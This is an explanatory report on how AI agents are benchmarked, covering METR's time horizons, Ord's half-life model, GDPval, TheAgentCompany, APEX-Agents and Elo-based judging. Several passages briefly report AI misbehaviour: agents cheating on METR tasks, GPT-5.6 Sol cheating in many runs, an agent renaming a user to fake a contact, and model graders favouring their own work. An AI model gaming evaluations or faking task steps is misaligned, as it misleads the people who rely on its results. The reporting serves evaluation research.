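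## Measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

Whether a task is worth giving to an agent depends largely on how long it would take a person and how likely the agent is to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of finishing. Unlike a pass rate, the time horizon has no fixed upper limit, although METR has to keep finding longer tasks to measure longer horizons.

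### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest are 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and take between one minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, and METR rates each at eight hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from four file names. One nine-minute task is to repair the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every task.

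The researchers then hired professionals in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR's staff estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

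People failed many of the longer tasks. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the failed attempts did not count towards the task lengths.

Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks produce a graded score, such as how much faster a program runs, and the researchers converted these to a pass or a fail by setting a threshold at human performance. Finally, they fitted a curve to each agent's results:

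p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance that an agent succeeds on a task that takes people t minutes. Fitting the curve to an agent's results gives its values of h and β. When t equals h, p = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same step as going from 10 to 20 hours.

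To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from their tasks and runs and refitted the curve to each one. The 95% confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It is wide when a few tasks strongly influence the estimate, because some samples leave those tasks out.

The original series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, and reaches 110 minutes with o3 in 2025. Over those six years, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with an uncertainty interval of 166 to 240 days.

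### GPT-5 as a worked example

METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures determine the whole curve. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with any chosen probability p:

length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), and β is about 0.81. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and (480/137)^0.81 is about 2.8. The predicted success rate is then 1/3.8, or roughly 26%.

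With a horizon of just over two hours, GPT-5 could therefore still finish some longer tasks, but it wasn't dependable on shorter ones. According to the curve, it would fail a fifth of 25-minute tasks.

GPT-5's chance of success varied widely among tasks near its horizon, rather than being about even on each. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

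### Ord's half-life model

Why should a longer task be harder at all, if an agent can do each part of it? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple answer. Suppose a task consists of many steps, that failing any step ruins the whole task, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work. Success then declines in the way a radioactive substance decays:

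p = 2^(−t / h)

The 50% time horizon h is now a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts every other horizon from the 50% one. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long, or about a third, because an agent with an 80% chance of finishing each of three consecutive stages has about a 51% chance of finishing all three. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, and Ord considers the difference from 0.322 to be within the margin of error.

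GPT-5 fits less well. Its ratio is 25/137 = 0.18, whereas Ord's model would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. The two curves differ most on long tasks:

| Task length | METR's logistic curve | Ord's model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

One likely reason is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. If every two-hour task had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed six times in a row on fewer than 2% of them, but it succeeded every time on about a third. Ord anticipated that when tasks have different failure rates, the average success rate would fall more slowly than any single half-life predicts, because agents still succeed on the easy ones. The half-life model could still be right about each individual task.

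METR's curve may also be wrong, and the 26% comes from that curve rather than directly from GPT-5's eight-hour runs. For more recent models, other reasonable curves give 80% horizons up to twice as long. If the same were true of GPT-5, its 80% horizon could be 50 minutes, slightly longer than Ord's model predicts. GPT-5's two published figures are therefore weak evidence against Ord's model.

Ord suggests that a constant failure rate would mean agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The people METR timed seem to have done better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. About half succeeded on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded at that length. They may have been better than agents at correcting mistakes, or the average may combine people of very different ability.

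Agents' ability to recover from mistakes was also changing. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by OpenAI's later reasoning model o1. Repeating an action that had failed was the main problem in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, but in only two of o1's 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, which better training might also reduce.

The model's predictions are particularly discouraging for high reliability. A 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% one, or two minutes for GPT-5. METR's logistic curve gives 30 seconds, but METR doesn't consider such estimates meaningful. It says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Such a benchmark would be hard to build, given that OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found faults in many times that share of tasks.

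### Horizons in 2025 and the revised suite

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and measured several models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives both sets of results, shown here in hours with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.9 (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
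| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.4 (0.7–2.4) | 1.7 (1.0–2.8) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |

On both sets of tasks, the longest horizon rose about fivefold in nine months. When Altman wrote in June 2025 about agents that could do real cognitive work, the best agents had an even chance of finishing software tasks of one and a half to two hours.

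The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. GPT-5's horizon grew by 55% although the model had not changed, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions shrank by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made growth since 2023 look faster, and the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

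METR also more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It had human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Timing people on such tasks is expensive, and many of the attempts fail.

Even the enlarged suite soon became too easy. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she thought this much too low. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because so few long tasks remained that could distinguish between strong models.

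In May, METR added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's horizon. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated in many runs.

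### How much the estimates depend on METR's choices

The published intervals account for chance in METR's selection of tasks, but not for errors in the task lengths or a badly chosen curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined these other sources of error, mainly using Opus 4.6, the model nearest the top of the scale.

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which usually shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

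METR also corrected a mistake in its procedure that month, an unnecessary penalty on steep curves. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A few tasks can affect the estimated horizon even more than the curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks in which the agent has to optimise something. Contamination seems a less likely explanation because Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also good at this kind of work elsewhere.

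The blog post *How to game the METR plot* also criticizes the original suite because only six of its tasks were two to four hours long, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model became no better at ordinary programming.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. Errors of this size probably make the longest horizons too long, because the tasks that look longest will include many whose length METR has overestimated. METR's tentative correction lowers the leading horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any figure from 0 to 60%.

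Ignoring failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If someone works on a task for five hours without finishing it, that is evidence that the task takes longer. METR left such attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026) took them into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The two corrections work in opposite directions and are about the same size, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

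ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis also found that the doubling time is much more robust than the horizons. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

This is because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change it. Such an error might arise if, as ErnestScribbler suggests, stronger people attempted the harder tasks. Their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are for most professionals, so METR would underestimate both the best models' horizons and the rate of growth. Testing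 this requires data that METR hasn't published.

Kwa and colleagues had seen how an error of this kind can distort a trend. When they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the developers who rated Verified's tasks underestimated the time needed for the easiest ones more than for the others. Weak models solve mainly easy tasks, so this would make their horizons too short and later progress look too fast.

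A gap of 20% or even 50% between two models' horizons therefore means little. The growth from a few minutes for GPT-4 to many hours for 2026 models is far larger than any of these errors, at least on the kinds of tasks METR uses.

### What a time horizon does not mean

In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors about common misreadings. The horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, but it is often misread as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once.

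The horizon also depends on whose times are used to measure the tasks. METR's participants were skilled but new to each task, so their times resemble those of a freelancer or a new employee. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than two hours.

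A task shorter than the horizon isn't necessarily safe to delegate. METR points out that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the need for supervision. An agent that needs help half as often will probably get stuck on more complicated problems, which take a person longer to sort out.

Time horizons differ most between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. Software, mathematics contests and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, but they grew about as fast. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to a lag of around two years. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more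 slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

In its note, METR attributes the short horizons for computer use partly to poor perception, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Sometimes task length doesn't predict success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. The note's author couldn't explain this.

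### Messier tasks

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and don't involve other people. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited, and whether the environment changed while the agent worked.

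Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, performance improved at similar rates in both. They found no sign that progress on the messier group was levelling off.

This is good evidence against one pessimistic explanation, that all the improvement came from the tidiest problems. It is weaker evidence about work messier than anything in the suite. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, and none involved a conversation with a person. In transcripts of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled when they had no feedback on their progress or had to seek out information they needed.

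Automatic scoring could itself favour the agents because, as METR points out in its note, AI companies can turn anything that a program can grade into a training exercise. To avoid overestimating practical ability, a benchmark designer has to make an automatically graded task more realistic than the exercises the companies already use.

### Week-long tasks and tasks of judgment

In an update of 20 November 2026, METR tried to address the shortage of long tasks and the reliance on automatic scoring. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some more open-ended ones.

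Among tasks that a program can check, the length that AI agents can finish continued to grow rapidly. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

These figures roughly agree with the earlier series. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025, a doubling every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in early October 2026. That doubling time is about 110 days, which lies between the January suite's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it continues the recent pace without further acceleration.

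A doubling every 3.6 months is much faster than the seven-month doubling in the original paper. Extending the seven-month trend, Kwa and colleagues expected agents to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around the middle of 2029. Starting from 40 hours, the faster rate would get there in between seven and eight months. It is less clear what such a horizon would mean in practice, because most projects that take a person months require working with others. METR's January note says that without any tasks of that kind, there is no right answer to how much help from a manager a long horizon assumes.

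Agents did worse when the work called for judgment. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded them. Designing a good evaluation takes some foresight about what a model might do and which results would be informative, and nobody can check the design by running a program. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

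The results were improving, however. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A borderline rating is consistent with the lack of useful designs if the bar is lower than METR's staff would want for their own research. Faisal summarises the same results as showing that no model cleared the bar.

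These ratings can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because they come from a few researchers' opinions of a few kinds of work, and the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" doesn't correspond to a number of hours. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check. Sayash Kapoor, who led the work on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

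The weaker results are consistent with how companies train agents. That training relies on quick rewards, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Companies' own measurements also show a gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest.

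## Knowledge work tested with expert graders and simulated offices

Programs can't reliably check most office work, just as they couldn't check the evaluations that METR's agents designed. Comparing the work with a single reference answer doesn't help much either, because two good lawyers can write quite different memos from the same brief.

Researchers have replaced the automatic test in three ways. Some ask experts to compare an agent's work with a professional's, without telling them which is which. Others have a grader score the work against a rubric. A third group builds a simulated workplace and checks at set points whether the agent has, for example, put the right file in the right folder.

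### How GDPval selects and grades its tasks

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is the best-known comparison by experts. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. The task lists came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. The 44 chosen occupations account for about $3 trillion in annual wages and include software developers, nurses, and audio and video technicians.

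Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. About two thirds of the tasks come with at least one file. At least three reviewers checked each task, partly to confirm that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the material supplied. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and reports scores for these. Half of the 220 take a professional five hours or more.

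The graders work in the same occupation as the task's author. They see the request and the files, then rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. For each model, the researchers collected three deliverables per task and had three experts grade each one, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in all. The main score, the win-or-tie rate, is the share of comparisons in which the expert rated the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

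Because ties count as successes, a score of 50% is a poor indicator that a model's work equals the professionals'. A model would score 100% if experts judged every comparison a tie, but 50% if it won half the comparisons and lost the rest.

The grading was also not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

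### One task from brief to verdict

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces the brief for a task in which the agent acts as a touring band's sound technician. The band's management needs a one-page stage plot, a diagram showing each venue where to put the musicians and their equipment. Two lead singers hear themselves through earpieces but also want floor loudspeakers, called wedges, in front of them. The drummer also sings, uses no earpieces, and wants a wedge diagonally in front. The bass player needs a microphone for banter and also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, which each need a separate connection box.

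The agent must produce a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. It could write a program that draws the page and then inspect the result as an image. It could easily swap left and right, because "stage right" means the performers' right as they face the audience, so the bass player belongs on the left of the page. The brief also puts the drums "center down stage", which normally means near the audience, although most bands put the drummer at the back. The agent has to guess which position the band wants because it can't ask them, as a technician could.

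An expert then compares the agent's plot with the professional's and has to justify the choice. The expert might prefer the agent's plot because its icons are clearer, or reject it because a connection box is missing, but there is no fixed penalty for unclear icons or a missing box. Two other experts judge the same plot, and three experts judge each of the agent's two other attempts. If the agent wins or ties six of the nine comparisons, its score on the task is 67%.

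### GDPval scores and what they depend on

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%. The margin of error at 95% confidence is between about two points, if the nine comparisons on each task were independent, and nearly seven, if they always agreed.

Scores rose quickly after that. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Thinking Beats Experts in 70.9% of Professional Tasks* lists 74.1% for the more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

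Individual verdicts are less reliable than these averages. Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins, on a measure that gives half credit when only one expert calls a tie. Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Random disagreements mostly average out over 1,980 comparisons, but a preference that the experts share would still skew the averages.

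Appearance probably influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of the time on slide decks and 14% on plain text, although the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its work and look at images of its pages removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

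Presentation matters in an office too, so this preference isn't simply an error. But it means the win-or-tie rate counts faults that somebody could fix in a minute the same as faults that make the work useless. To separate them, the researchers asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, 3% of all ratings, were for faults such as giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

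GPT-5 won 39% of the time and lost about 61%. If the sample was typical, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and nearly 2% were dangerous. Most of its work would therefore be usable despite the losses, but a user would still have to find the deliverables that weren't.

### Speed and cost after review

OpenAI stated in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 produced GDPval deliverables more than 11 times as fast as professionals and at less than 1% of the cost. OpenAI based these figures on historical data, and they cover only producing a first version. The equivalent figure for GPT-5 was 90 times as fast.

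Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what happens when a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate, and H the time the professional needs to do the task alone. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.12, and the cost advantage shrinks from 474 to 1.18. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been quicker working alone.

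The same formula applies to the later models. If GPT-5.2 was 11 times as fast as a professional, it took about 37 minutes. Counting its ties as successes, the expected time is 37 + 109 + 0.291 × 404, or about 264 minutes, so using the model is 1.5 times as fast as working alone. For GPT-5.5, the speedup would be at most 2.4 times, even if the model took no time at all. A perfect model could not exceed 404/109, or 3.7 times, unless people became quicker at reviewing.

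These estimates are probably too pessimistic in two respects. The 109 minutes come from graders who had to study at least two deliverables and write a justification, so someone checking a single draft might need much less time. With half an hour of review, the factor for GPT-5.2 rises to about 2.2. The formula also assumes that the professional throws away every losing draft, although many of GPT-5's were usable. In other respects the estimates are too favourable. They leave out the time to write a detailed brief and assume that the reviewer notices every bad deliverable. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

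### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval's requests give the full context of each task, whereas finding out what somebody wants is often a large part of office work. To see how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers ran this test only on GPT-5, and later models may do better.

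GDPval also gives the agent just one attempt, whereas a manager who receives a report usually asks for changes, and a good employee learns from them what the manager prefers. The benchmark excludes tasks that require much tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. Tacit knowledge includes things that nobody at a firm has written down, such as which client dislikes long emails or which sales figures nobody trusts.

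Matching an expert on a chosen deliverable is much less than doing the expert's job, so a GDPval score of 84.9% doesn't mean that a model can do 84.9% of the work in the occupations tested. The technician who draws the stage plot also has to set up the equipment, listen during rehearsal and deal with a microphone that fails halfway through a song. An occupation could qualify for GDPval even if up to 40% of its work wasn't digital. The 220 published tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that the researchers counted in O*NET.

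### TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark released nine months before GDPval, covers some of what GDPval excludes. It gives agents 175 tasks in a simulated small software company, in areas such as programming, project management, finance and human resources. The agent uses real office programs for managing projects, storing code, sharing files and sending messages, all filled with invented company data (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025). Language models play the agent's colleagues and answer its messages.

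In one task, the agent has to close a project's current work period. It moves unfinished work to the next period, tells the people responsible, runs a program that measures how much of the code the tests cover, and uploads a report. It then revises the report after feedback from a simulated manager. A script checks these steps separately, so an agent that completes only some of them gets partial credit.

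Half of the marks for a task depend on the share of checkpoint points the agent earns, and it gets the other half only if it finishes everything. An agent that earns three quarters of the points scores 37.5%. Even a nearly complete job thus counts less than half as much as a complete one, which makes sense if somebody else would have to discover what was missing.

In the first version of the paper, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24% of the tasks. In the 2025 version, the best agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro and completed 30%, or scored 39% with partial credit. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but the results give a fair picture of office agents around the time of Altman's June post.

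Many of the failures would have been surprising in a human employee. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. Some agents couldn't get past a pop-up window in the file-sharing program. Another couldn't find the person it needed to ask, so it gave a different user that person's name. Agents did better at programming than at administration and finance, although people would find many of the clerical tasks easier than programming. This pattern is consistent with training that emphasizes checkable answers.

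The simulated colleagues make the benchmark more realistic than one that gives the agent only a written brief, but they are easier to deal with than real colleagues. They have no work of their own, and they know only what the researchers wrote for them. The programmed checks also cover only what their designers thought to check.

AutomationBench, a more recent benchmark, has agents carry out business processes in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis's version, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, gives an agent no credit for a task if it breaks something it should have left alone. Scores on AutomationBench remain low, with OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reporting 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

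### APEX-Agents and grading by rubric

*APEX-Agents* (2026) combines a simulated workplace with rubric-based grading. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created 33 "worlds", each with its own files and software, and wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. The tasks include reviewing contracts and valuing companies in spreadsheets. When the benchmark appeared in January, the best first-attempt scores were 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting.

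These scores look far worse than GDPval's, but the two benchmarks count success differently. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes a setup in which a language model reads the agent's answer and the files it changed, then decides whether they meet each criterion. The agent passes only if its work meets all of them. On GDPval, work with an error can still win if the professional's version is worse.

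An all-or-nothing rule also becomes harsher as the rubric gets longer. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would meet all the criteria 86% of the time on a rubric with three, but only 6% of the time on a rubric with 55. The median rubric in Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs, has 55 criteria. A low pass rate can therefore mean useless work or work with one omission, and the average share of criteria met helps distinguish them.

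*BankerToolBench* (2026), which presents a competing benchmark, reports that the banking tasks in APEX-Agents typically have fewer than three grading criteria and take a person 1.36 hours on average, and that only 17% of them require a file. If these figures are right, long rubrics can't explain the low scores, but the tasks cover less of a banker's work than the benchmark's description suggests.

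Newer models do better on similar tests. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional tasks in 55 fields, OpenAI reported about 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, compared with 46.9% for GPT-5.5. APEX-Agents scores depend on the setup, so comparing them requires care. *Is Bash All You Need?* used each model's default reasoning effort, while the public leaderboard uses the maximum.

### What each method can detect

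| Method | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison by experts | Overall quality, including faults that nobody listed in advance | Plausible errors that take long to check, and whether even the better version is good enough |
| Rubric | Specific content, such as a correct figure or a required clause | Faults that the rubric's author didn't expect |
| Checkpoints in a simulated workplace | Whether files, messages and records are as they should be | The quality of the writing and reasoning |

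In Harvey LAB-AA, work that meets every criterion in the rubric still scores zero if it contains a serious fabrication. Human experts had told Harvey, a company that makes legal AI, that invented facts were a main reason for rejecting otherwise thorough work, so Artificial Analysis added a separate check that compares each deliverable with the case documents. The check doesn't cover citations of statutes and earlier cases, so it could miss a made-up precedent.

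The methods also differ in consistency. A checkpoint program gives the same verdict on the same result every time, but that verdict can be wrong every time, as the hidden tests in SWE-bench show. Rubric criteria leave less room for taste than asking graders which of two reports is better, but they shift some of the judgement to the person who writes the rubric, who has to decide what matters before seeing any work.

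### When a model replaces the expert

Grading one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly a working year, because each comparison takes more than an hour. OpenAI therefore trained a model to do the comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. But the grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often when judging strong OpenAI models. This is consistent with earlier findings that language models favour their own answers. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts and doesn't regard the automatic grader as a full substitute.

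The research company Artificial Analysis relies entirely on model judges in GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 public tasks. The judges compare two models' deliverables with each other, and the results determine an Elo rating, a scale best known from chess. On the usual version of the scale, the expected score of A against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

where A and B stand for the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

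A rating only makes sense relative to its scale, and this scale has changed several times. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the first version, in which Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. On 3 June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769. Two weeks later, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced several judges, allowed longer runs and set human performance at 1000, the ratings were 1638 and 1531. The models had dropped by 252 and 238 points without getting any worse. Claude Opus 4.8 still led by a similar margin under the new method, 107 points compared with 121 before.

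The current judges are models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which should reduce the effect of any one model's bias toward its own work. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so their order is uncertain. Two of the three models come from companies with no model among the judges, which suggests that this bias doesn't determine the ranking. But judges from different companies could still share other biases, for example toward long and tidy reports.

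It is harder to tell this way whether models have overtaken people. According to Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, criticised the June version for using AI judges and public questions, and for not making clear what its human rating meant. Expert grading gives some reason to share his doubt. On the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 implied an expected score of about 95% against human work rated 1000. OpenAI's own figure was 84.9%, even with every tie counted as a full success. The longer runs may have improved the model's work, and Elo predictions are less reliable across such a wide gap. The AI judges may also have graded models more generously than human experts do. The benchmark now sets its scale by fixing a DeepSeek model at 1600 instead of using human performance.

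## Paid projects and employers' own tasks

GDPval and the simulated offices use tasks written for a benchmark. Other tests use work that a client or an employer wanted done and, in many cases, had already priced. The test designers therefore have less room to pick problems that suit their grader. They still have to select jobs that the owner will share and whose results an outsider can judge.

### Freelance programming jobs worth $1 million

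Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. It consists of more than 1,400 programming jobs from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The jobs were worth $1 million in total, and each paid between $50 for a small bug fix and $32,000 for a new feature. They were all for work on the software of Expensify, which makes an app for expense claims.

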